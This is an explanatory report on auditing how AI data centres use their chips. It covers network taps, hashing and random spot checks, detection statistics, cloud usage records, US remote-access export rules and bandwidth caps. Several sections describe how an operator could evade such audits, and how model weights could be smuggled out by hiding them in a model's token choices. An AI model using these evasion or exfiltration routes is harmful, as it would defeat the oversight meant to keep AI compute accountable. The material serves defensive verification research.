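# How much to record, and where: completeness, granularity and cost in auditing AI compute

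## What a compute audit checks and where it can look

An AI compute audit is a check on how an operator used the chips in a data centre. Training a leading AI model, or running one for millions of users, takes thousands of specialised processors working for months. Most of them are GPUs; Google's equivalents are TPUs. A government that wants to enforce a rule about such work needs a way to learn what those processors did, and so do rival states that have promised each other restraint. The operator supplies one account, by declaring its workloads. The auditor has to find out whether that account is true and whether it leaves anything out. (Many papers call the operator the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier".)

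Researchers build the audit around chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little physical space. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Most of the designs have not yet been built, and most of the cost figures are estimates by a small group of researchers.

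### What the operator declares

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The account of use is the sensitive part. It includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, and the data that went into training and everyday use, so the auditor would examine it only through technology that keeps the contents secret. Baker and colleagues split the auditor's task into four subgoals:

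- **1.A:** the declared work really happened as declared, for instance this code and this data did produce this model.
- **1.B:** the declared work, taken as accurate, complies with the rules.
- **2.A:** no large undeclared work ran on the declared clusters.
- **2.B:** no large undeclared clusters exist.

"Large" means roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Baker and colleagues leave smaller uses out of scope, partly because small violations are hard to tell from noise in checks that rely on sampling and approximation.

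Evidence from inside a declared data centre bears mainly on 1.A and 2.A. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) aim to serve these two subgoals with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link. For 1.B, the same evidence identifies which model and data the auditor should examine, but somebody still has to run the safety tests or search the data for forbidden content. A tap doesn't help with 2.B, because it is attached to a cable in a building the auditor already knows about. It would also miss a hidden cluster in a back room of a declared site if the room had its own wiring, so inspectors would have to find the room themselves.

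Finding undeclared sites is a separate task that needs its own tools, and by some accounts it is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that it is the first part of enforcement to become intractable as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Using public records and satellite images, the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, equivalent to some 10,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, but may miss smaller ones.

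Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful about finding small sites in the United States. A group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 households, and would almost always stand out if it had its own electricity meter. If it shared a factory's meter, finding it could take tens of thousands of physical inspections a year. Parshall calls this search for missing chips "completeness". In an audit of a declared site, "completeness" means only that the declaration covers everything the known machines did.

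An operator that wants to cheat will target whichever of the four subgoals gives it the best chance of escaping detection, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification regime as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Perfect taps at declared sites do little good if a rival can easily build an undeclared one. The auditor also has to consider the subgoals together, because an operator might do half of a forbidden job on declared machines and half elsewhere, with each half too small to trip a threshold. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal.

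### From the GPU to the edge of the building

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, describes a cluster that is a useful reference for prices and quantities in this field. The cluster is a pod, a group of servers that the builder installs and wires as one unit, with 32 servers and 256 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre uses pods of this type. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion for 200,000 GPUs, including land and utilities. Cankaya divides that total by some 780 pods to get about $12 million per pod. Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 5% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. One per cent is $120,000 for the pod and $93 million for the site.

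The smallest unit in the pod is the GPU, with its memory in the same package. Each server holds eight GPUs, joined by very fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and the servers sit in racks. Leaf switches connect the servers of a pod, spine switches connect the leaf switches, and further ports on the spine switches lead to other pods. All these links between GPUs make up the compute network. A storage network connects the servers to the file systems. The compute and storage networks form the backend network, which engineers also call "east-west". A third network, the frontend, carries traffic to and from the outside world, called edge or "north-south" traffic, over a few optical fibres that leave the building.

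Copper cables work up to three to five metres, and longer links need optical fibre. An auditor can tap a fibre with a simple piece of glass that splits off some of the light, but tapping a copper cable requires electronics to receive and resend the signal.

The data sent over these links depends on the work. In training, each group of GPUs processes different examples and computes gradients, the adjustments that would improve the model. The groups then pool their gradients so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and start the next step. If a model is too big for one GPU, it is split across several, which exchange activations, the intermediate values of the calculation. This also happens in inference, when the finished model answers requests. In inference, one set of servers may process the prompt and build a "KV cache", a store of intermediate values for the text so far, then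 send it to another set that generates the answer piece by piece. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used four servers for a unit that processes prompts and 18 for a unit that generates answers, so both fit inside the reference pod.

| Boundary | In training | In inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to GPU within a server | Activations and other partial results of a split model | The same |
| Server to server within a pod | Partial results, gradients | Partial results, KV caches |
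| Pod to pod | Gradients | Possibly very little, if one pod holds the whole serving unit |
| Servers to storage | Datasets in, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) out | Model weights, some KV caches |
| Building edge | Code, commands, new data, perhaps the finished model | Prompts, answers, diagnostics |

Backend traffic need not travel any higher in the network than its destination requires, which affects every design for monitoring it. Two GPUs in one server can exchange activations without sending anything through the leaf switch. A tap between racks therefore copies all traffic that leaves a rack and misses all traffic that stays inside one. How much a tap misses depends on how much work fits below it. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 TPUs, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without sending any traffic through a tap placed between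 pods. The reference pod is far too small for that, so a large training run on a cluster of reference pods has to send gradients between pods, where a tap can copy them.

Edge traffic, such as incoming prompts and outgoing answers, passes through every level of the network, so the auditor can record it at the top, where there are the fewest fibres. The volume is also comparatively small. Cankaya estimates it at under 1 gigabit per second for a busy pod, whose links to other pods can carry more than 100,000 times as much.

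In principle, monitoring the edge alone would be enough. The operator must send instructions to its machines and get results back, so if the auditor could account for every bit of both, secret work would be useless. But edge taps can only catch the smuggling, because the secret work itself leaves no direct trace at the edge. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which stops the operator from extracting the results of a covert workload but does not directly prevent the workload. The case for edge taps therefore depends on how narrow the auditor can make the remaining hidden channels, the routes for information that the evidence system fails to record or explain. Backend taps are a second line of defence in case those channels are wider than hoped.

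Some sites keep the compute, storage and frontend networks on separate switches, while others let storage and frontend traffic share switches, so the auditor has to tell the two apart. NVIDIA's newer NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs over copper, which keeps inside the rack much of the traffic that older designs sent over fibre.

### Coverage, granularity and what the auditor keeps

A claim that a scheme "monitors 100%" of a cluster may refer to any of three separate choices, so it can be true but uninformative.

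Coverage is the share of the relevant links or activity that the evidence system can observe. Granularity is the smallest unit that the evidence can distinguish, such as the site, a pod, a rack, a GPU, or one computation. Taps on every fibre leaving the building give complete coverage of edge traffic, but without further labels they cannot show which pod produced an answer. Power meters on one rack in ten give finer granularity but cover only a tenth of the site. Coverage depends on guards and inspectors as much as on electronics. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the facility, since traffic on a single unrecorded cable would bypass the taps.

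Keeping the full content lets the auditor later inspect anything or repeat any computation, but storage fills quickly. Baker and colleagues estimate traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second for each tap, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, far smaller than the data itself, that changes completely if a single bit changes. A timestamped hash acts as a commitment. The operator keeps the data and the auditor keeps the hash, so the operator can no longer alter the data without the auditor finding out. However, the operator must be able to produce exactly the same bits on demand. Cankaya warns that losing one random number from a packet's header makes the hash impossible to reproduce, and networks do not normally store headers for long.

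The auditor can also keep only random samples, whose value depends on the operator not knowing in advance which traffic will be sampled. Or it can keep only byte counts, which give an upper bound on how much information passed but don't show what it was.

An audit can cover every link and still record very little of the traffic, as in Cankaya's proposal for the links between pods. It puts an optical splitter on every link but reads only one link at a time, chosen at random, and captures about 0.01% of the traffic. Coverage is 100% in the sense that any transfer might be recorded. Whether 0.01% is enough is a question of sampling mathematics, and depends on how many violations an operator would need to commit.

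### Slowdown and time to detection

"Delay" also has two meanings in this literature, and they pull against each other less than one might expect.

One is that monitoring can slow the monitored work. A device that receives a signal and sends it on again delays every packet slightly. Users will not notice this at the edge, because a language model already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of one). On the compute network, however, GPUs wait for one another's results, so a late gradient can leave expensive machines idle. A passive splitter avoids the delay but weakens the light signal.

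The other is the time between a violation and its discovery. Cankaya separates the two by having the taps do only simple work at full speed (copy, timestamp, hash) and leaving the analysis to other machines later. The auditor can then spend weeks on a hard case without slowing any jobs. The analysis can still take too long, because a secret training run discovered after the model is in use has already served its purpose.

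Parshall offers one way to set a deadline for finding a hidden cluster. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a training run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better tools. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/(*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>) years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a treaty that slows these rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, that limit is about two years, which Parshall uses as the inspectors' deadline. Parshall puts today's growth at 1.37-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms. At those rates the limit is less than nine months even if spending stays flat, so an auditor working without such a treaty would have to be correspondingly faster.

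### An operator that cheats only if it can stay hidden

How good the evidence needs to be depends on the adversary. Most designs assume that the operator has the skills and money of a leading state, lets the auditor install equipment and behaves correctly in public, but will cheat in any way it expects to go unnoticed. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. It gains nothing by cutting the taps, as an openly hostile operator could, because the auditor would see the records stop, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself.

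This assumption makes an affordable audit conceivable. The auditor only has to make cheating unattractive, not impossible, and can do so by ensuring that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the gain. If the operator would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain by cheating, a detection probability above 10% is enough in theory.

That reasoning has two weaknesses. A state that believes a decisive advantage is within reach may break the rules even if it is likely to be caught. A mismatch in the records is also weak evidence of wrongdoing if mismatches are common for innocent reasons, because a guilty operator can blame a faulty device. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to focused investigations and then temporary pauses of the cluster.

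Assurance, on this basis, states how much undeclared activity could escape notice, how confident the auditor is in that figure, and what the operator is assumed to be able to do. An auditor might report 95% confidence that undeclared work took up less than 1% of a site's capacity, assuming an operator that controls all the software but cannot tamper with the taps. The claim is hard to use if any of these parts is missing. One per cent is fewer than three GPUs in the reference pod but 2,000 at the 200,000-GPU site, which is already close to what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale. A gap of 10% at that site, or 20,000 GPUs, is serious because Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s running without interruption for two years could pretrain a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

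The assumptions about the operator matter as much as the percentages. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, the operator controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states of its machines, while the auditor has one electricity meter. The analysis assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared computation really ran. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so any limit on hidden work derived from the analysis needs some other check to support subgoal 1.A.

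"Assurance" has a broader meaning in company audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led from the research institute AVERI, use it for an auditor's confidence in conclusions about a company's safety and security practices as a whole. They define four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a review of one system that lasts a few weeks, costs $300,000 to $600,000 by a very rough estimate, and relies largely on what the company says. AAL-2 lasts months and gives the auditor records of how the company allocated its computing, but cannot reveal undisclosed training runs. At AAL-3 an auditor can detect major undisclosed runs, but only "given adequate compute accounting", so assurance in the broader sense depends on assurance in the narrower one. AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade", should reveal even fairly small undisclosed runs despite active deception.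 In January 2026 they considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet, and guessed that AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

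## Complete records and random checks

Repeating everything a large site computes would take a second site of the same size. Most designs therefore record everything using few resources, and limit the more resource-intensive checking to a small random sample of the record. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The operator has to commit to every record before the auditor chooses which ones to check, since otherwise the operator could make only those records accurate.

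### From a hash to a verdict

When a user's prompt enters a pod and the answer leaves over the same link, the tap receives both as part of one stream of bytes, along with file transfers, administrators' commands and other users' traffic. It cuts the stream into groups of packets and hashes each group, without identifying where the answer begins or ends. Cankaya keeps the tap this simple because a device that doesn't interpret traffic gives an attacker little to exploit.

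The hashes travel to the auditor over a fibre, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre. The operator has the original traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. In Cankaya's earlier note on network taps, the tap also added a timestamp. In the newer design, each party records when each hash arrives, because a malicious tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp.

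The operator keeps the plaintext (the readable original) and writes a manifest, its account of what the hashes cover. In one entry, the operator might state that all the hashes between two times belong to the answer to one request. The auditor can test any entry, so it does not have to trust the manifest.

Weeks or months later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them. The operator feeds the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical details of the original run into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own facility. Each side supplies one of these computers, and ideally a third party does too. The computers hash the plaintext again and compare the results with the auditor's hashes. Then they re-run the computation, compare its output with the recorded output and check the work against the rules. They release a short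 verdict only if they all reach the same one. The auditor never sees the prompt or the model.

A matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the data since the tap saw it. An operator that sent forbidden work through the tap and kept the plaintext would pass the hash comparison every time. The re-run and the screening have to expose the false description, so a "check" has to include them as well as the hash comparison.

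Checking late also lets the auditor analyze old records with new software, so an operator that disguises a job today has to evade programs that haven't been written yet. This works only while the operator is required to keep the plaintext.

### How many checks are enough

Let *p* be the share of items that a check would expose as bad. One random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one bad item is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

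An auditor that finds nothing wrong can use the same formula to find the largest *p* that would still have a 5% chance of giving a clean result. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. So *n* clean checks exclude a bad share above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This means that an operator with a larger bad share would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the operator is honest with 95% probability.

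Own calculations from these formulas give the following values:

| Random checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of items are bad | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are bad | Bad share that a clean result excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | above 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | above 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | above 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | above 0.03% |

Cankaya and colleagues give an example that fits the same curve: 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

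The formula does not depend on the size of the site. Ten thousand clean checks exclude the same percentage whether the operator has committed to a hundred million items or a hundred trillion, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Random checks therefore suit very large sites, where the same number of checks is a smaller part of the total work.

But a fixed percentage represents more computing at a larger site, and 0.03% of the 200,000-GPU site is 60 GPUs. If a treaty limited undeclared work to the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the auditor would need about 600 clean checks at a site with 20,000 GPUs and 6,000 at one with 200,000. Random checks also give weaker limits for shorter periods. Ten thousand checks spread over a year come to about 190 a week, which can rule out only a bad share above 1.6% in any one week.

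The longer an operator keeps cheating, the more likely random checks are to catch it. *Fides*, an open-source simulation of commitments and spot checks, includes a device that hides a training step in batches of ordinary inference. The checks have about a 46% chance of exposing it in each batch and a more than 99.7% chance over ten batches. In a sample run, they caught it in the third batch. Because the activity records in *Fides* are synthetic, the simulation supports the arithmetic but does not show that an auditor could recognise covert training on real hardware.

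### What a gap does to the result

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the auditor samples from everything the site did. If the record covers only a share *c* of the work, and the operator knows which part is missing, it would move its cheating there first. The checks don't cover the missing share, 1 − *c*, so in the worst case all of it is bad. Adding what could remain hidden in the recorded part gives a bound of about (1 − *c*) + *c*(3/*n*). The table, again calculated for this report, shows the bad share that could go undetected when every check passes.

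| Share recorded | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 1.10% | 0.40% | 0.13% |
| 99% | 1.99% | 1.30% | 1.03% |
| 90% | 10.90% | 10.27% | 10.03% |

At the 200,000-GPU site, 10,000 clean checks leave room for 60 hidden GPUs if the record is complete and about 2,060 if it is 99% complete. A million checks would lower the second figure only to about 2,001, which is slightly worse than the result of 300 checks on a complete record. An auditor with an incomplete record should therefore spend money on closing the gap first.

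A gap of 1% is easy to create. Leaving eight of 780 pods untapped would create one, as would a tap that goes offline for 15 minutes at the same time every day. The formula assumes that the operator can make full use of the gap, which may be too pessimistic, because 15 minutes may be too short to load a model and do useful work. But the auditor would need separate evidence of this for every kind of work they are worried about.

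A recorder can miss far more than 1% of transfers and still be useful if the operator cannot predict which ones it will miss. Cankaya's optical sampler for the links between pods is unpredictable in this way because it might read any link at any moment. If only some links were tapped, the operator could send illicit transfers over the others. If the sampler captures each transfer independently at rate *r*, the probability that it captures at least one of *m* illicit transfers is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>. At Cankaya's rate of 0.01%, that probability is 9.5% for 1,000 transfers, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000 (own calculations). A training run that exchanged gradients 100,000 times would almost certainly leave a trace, while a job that needed 300 transfers would have a 97% chance of leaving none.

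This calculation assumes that transfers are sampled independently. If the sampler stays on one link for a minute, it misses thousands of transfers on another link together, so the auditor gets roughly one chance to catch them instead of thousands. Detection also depends on how many captured transfers the auditor checks. If the auditor examines only one in ten, the effective rate falls to 0.001%, and the operator can make 300,000 illicit transfers before its risk of being caught reaches 95%.

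### The size of one item

The amount of computing needed for a check depends on the smallest piece of work that the auditor can check separately. Cankaya and colleagues describe two extremes. If one hash covered a whole month of traffic, the auditor would store almost nothing but would have to repeat a month of computing to check it. If every network packet had its own hash, each check would take very little computing, but there would be an enormous number of hashes. In their worked example, a hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the operator needs both prompts to reproduce it.

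For a given number of checks, the auditor repeats less work when the items are smaller. Over a year of work at the 780-pod site, 3,000 checks are enough to exclude a bad share above 0.1%. If the smallest item is one pod's work for a day, the auditor has to repeat about 1% of everything the site did. This falls to 0.04% if the item is one pod's work for an hour, and to below 0.001% if it is a minute. The assurance is the same in each case, at least for an operator that concentrates its cheating in as few items as possible.

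Hashing very small items takes more storage, because every hash is 32 bytes long however little it covers. In a deliberately wasteful case, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one hash per packet at a site with 100,000 GPUs would take 200 petabytes a year, compared with 1,260 petabytes for the plaintext. Grouping 150 packets under each hash would cut the hashes to about 1.3 petabytes. A Merkle tree, which *Fides* uses, can further reduce what the auditor stores. It hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which the auditor keeps. To check one item out of a million, the auditor needs only that item and 20 other hashes from the operator.

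Hashing small items can also endanger privacy, because an auditor who cannot reverse a hash can still hash every likely text and look for a match. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, a list of 200,000 hashes would be enough to reveal every word. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month a specialised chip could guess meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together. Including unpredictable data in the wrapper, such as a precise time, would also prevent the guessing.

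The auditor has to select items in proportion to the computing they represent, whatever the size of the items. Suppose a manifest lists a million chat answers and one training run. An auditor that picks from the list at random will almost never pick the training run, even if it used half of the site's capacity. Sampling random moments of GPU time solves this.

A small share of bad computing can still do serious harm if the harm does not depend on the amount of computing. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and a handful of answers might be enough for that. Theft of model weights is similar. If an operator hid a one-terabyte model in 1,260 petabytes of output, fewer than one byte in a million would be bad, and the auditor would need about 3.8 million checks for a 95% chance of hitting one.

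Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study an attacker that hides model weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing between plausible next tokens. They limit how much hidden information each answer can carry. For one model, they cut it to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise hold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

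### Checks that miss and alarms that are false

The reasoning so far assumes that a check never misses a bad item. If a check recognises a bad item only with probability *s*, then *n* clean checks rule out only bad shares above about 3/(*sn*). With *s* at 10%, 10,000 clean checks rule out bad shares above about 0.3%, instead of 0.03% with perfect checks. If *s* is zero for some method of cheating, no number of checks will find it, so that method has the same effect as a gap in the record.

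*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested how well re-running recognises bad answers. In its setting, a company suspects that an attacker controls one of its servers. The server picks each token using a random seed, so a trusted machine with the same seed should pick the same tokens. But small numerical differences between GPU runs can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied. Across four open models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens from uncompromised servers failed to match, so 41% to 87% of those servers' answers contained at least one mismatch.

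A mismatch alone is therefore almost useless as evidence. The researchers instead looked at how close the choice had been, since rounding rarely overturns a clear winner. When the attacker didn't have the seed, their method detected every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker that knew the seed could restrict itself to near-ties. On one Qwen model the method still caught every such stream at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but on another it caught none at 0.030 bits within 250 answers. That rate is slow for stealing a large model but fast enough for a password or another small secret.

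False alarms cause trouble even at rates that sound low. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, an honest operator that faces 10,000 checks a year will set off about ten alarms, and has less than one chance in 10,000 of setting off none. If 0.03% of the items checked are bad, about three alarms in thirteen will be real. To keep an honest operator's risk of any false alarm below 1% a year, the rate has to be about one in a million checks.

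The 3/*n* rule also no longer applies, because the auditor doesn't have a clean result. At 95% confidence, ten alarms in 10,000 checks are compatible with an underlying alarm rate of up to 0.17%. An auditor that knows the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1% can exclude a bad share above 0.07%, but one that knows nothing about that rate can exclude only a share above 0.17%, almost six times the figure for a clean result.

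Pooling the evidence works better than reacting to each mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a fixed rule that flags a stream of answers at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' classifier would classify as dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*), where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a certain kind and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The factor λ, which is fixed before the answer is checked, sets how much that answer can change the score.

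On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%. The method averages seven such scores, each for a different kind of mismatch. With another 0.5% for errors in estimating *q*, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on. No honest stream in the experiments set off an alarm.

The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the researchers estimated *q*. A company checking its own servers can keep these fixed. In an audit between rivals, the operator would have a reason to make its machines look noisy while the auditor was measuring *q*, because deliberate mismatches are easier to hide when the auditor expects more accidental ones.

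### Malfunction or cheating

Even when a mismatch is real, the auditor can't tell from it alone what caused it. Cankaya lists covert evasion, a memory bit flipped by a cosmic ray and a mistake in the checking software as possible causes. The agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let an operator cheat at a rate that looks like the normal fault rate.

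Cankaya's design partly addresses this problem by treating different kinds of failure differently. An operator that cannot produce plaintext matching the hash fails the challenge outright. This is strict, since disks do break, but the operator can keep extra copies. If the plaintext matches but the re-run gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the checking computers disagree, and in that case no verdict leaves the room. The auditor's computer could fake such disagreements to leak secrets one bit at a time, so both sides agree in advance on a maximum number of faults.

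An operator could also use hardware failures as cover. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from the interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3, that a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. An operator could fake a failure to explain a missing answer, or signal to the outside by choosing when an answer breaks off, though these signals would add up to only about a kilobit a day. To catch fake failures, the researchers suggest searching the recorded traffic for suspicious failure rates.

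That search would need data from many days. If failures are independent, the daily count varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so ten fake failures in one day would not stand out. Ten extra failures every day for a month would put the total more than five standard deviations above what was expected, if the auditor knew the true failure rate.

A complete record also lets the auditor follow up on an alarm. If the alarm concerns one pod on one day, the auditor can make another 1,000 random checks of that pod's records for the day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, these should produce about one more alarm if all the pod's work was legitimate. If a tenth of the work was illicit and the checks can recognise it, they should produce about a hundred. A persistent software bug could also produce a cluster of alarms, so the two sides would still need an agreed way to settle the cause. Cankaya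 leaves that procedure open and asks for ideas from people who have worked on the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Setting a fault limit also requires data on how often an honest operator's equipment fails a check, and pilots could supply it. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

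## Usage records and bandwidth limits

Hashing and re-running need new equipment, but cloud providers already keep some usage records for billing. These show how many chips each customer had and for how long. Maintenance systems also record how much power the machines drew and how much data they exchanged. These records are the cheapest evidence an auditor could ask for because providers already collect them, and the least intrusive because they contain no prompts or code.

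### What a provider already knows

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that these records could support AI regulation. They used privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to find out what providers collect.

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
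| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and network traffic of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | By changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of single chips and their memory | Some do | The same |
| Code, data and training settings | No | |

Chip-hours give an upper limit on the computing a customer can have done. An NVIDIA H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 40,000 of them can perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Real training jobs reach only part of that speed. At the 34% of peak that Heim and colleagues assume, the total is about 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. The limit holds whatever the customer was doing, but it doesn't show whether the chips trained one large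 model or fifty small ones, or answered questions.

A customer could stay below a limit on total computing by training for a month with one provider and then moving to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer who rents 40,000 chips for a month stands out even if the month's total is below the limit.

To learn the type of work, the provider has to look at the cluster's behaviour. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips almost uniformly busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Software can learn such patterns. Classifiers trained on records from a computing cluster at MIT could identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model architectures an AI job used.

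That figure probably overstates how accurate the method would be in practice. In such tests, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody tried to disguise them. An error rate of 5% is also high when the result may be used to accuse someone. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs were illicit, a classifier that was right 95% of the time would flag 95 of them along with 495 legitimate ones. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since proposed a classifier for training that uses readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The chip itself reports these readings, so an operator with full control of the machine can falsify them.

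The records are most useful when the provider and the customer are separate companies, because the provider then has little reason to lie for the customer. Several leading AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that owns them, so their billing records are just another part of the operator's declaration.

### The American rules of November 2026

Until recently, US export law did not require foreign data centres to identify who was renting American chips from them. The Commerce Department held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

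In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A data centre that was already supplying such customers has 90 days to get a licence.

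"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 H100s (own calculation), or three of the reference pods. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres combined, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's computing over several buildings.

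The duties mostly concern identity and ownership. Data centres and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who controls them. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that overseas data centres serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users. Anyone who ships chips without a licence to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has a separate reporting duty.

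To apply the threshold, a provider has to know how much capacity each customer's corporate family can use, which is the rate that Heim and colleagues wanted recorded. The licence duty also has an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. To apply it, the provider needs to know more, because it can't tell from a customer's name and chip count whether the chips are used to run a recommender system or train a language model.

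### Letting tokens through and holding gradients back

An auditor can limit bandwidth to make training impractical, instead of inferring from records what type of work the chips are doing. Copies of a model in training have to pool their gradients, while copies that serve different users don't need to communicate. If the links between groups of chips are slow enough, each group can still answer users' questions, but the groups can hardly train a model together. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to each other and no easy way to connect to other chips.

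Training requires far more network traffic than inference. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each copy of the model must send about 130 gigabytes a second and receive as much. For inference with the same model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin start from published benchmarks of up to about 10,000 tokens a second per GPU. At that rate and two bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly 1/100,000 of the training figure.

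A cap of 10 megabytes a second (MB/s) on a 72-GPU rack would provide seven times the bandwidth that its text traffic needs. A model with a trillion parameters produces a one-terabyte update even at one byte per parameter, and sending it under the cap would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. An ordinary training run needs to exchange such an update every few seconds.

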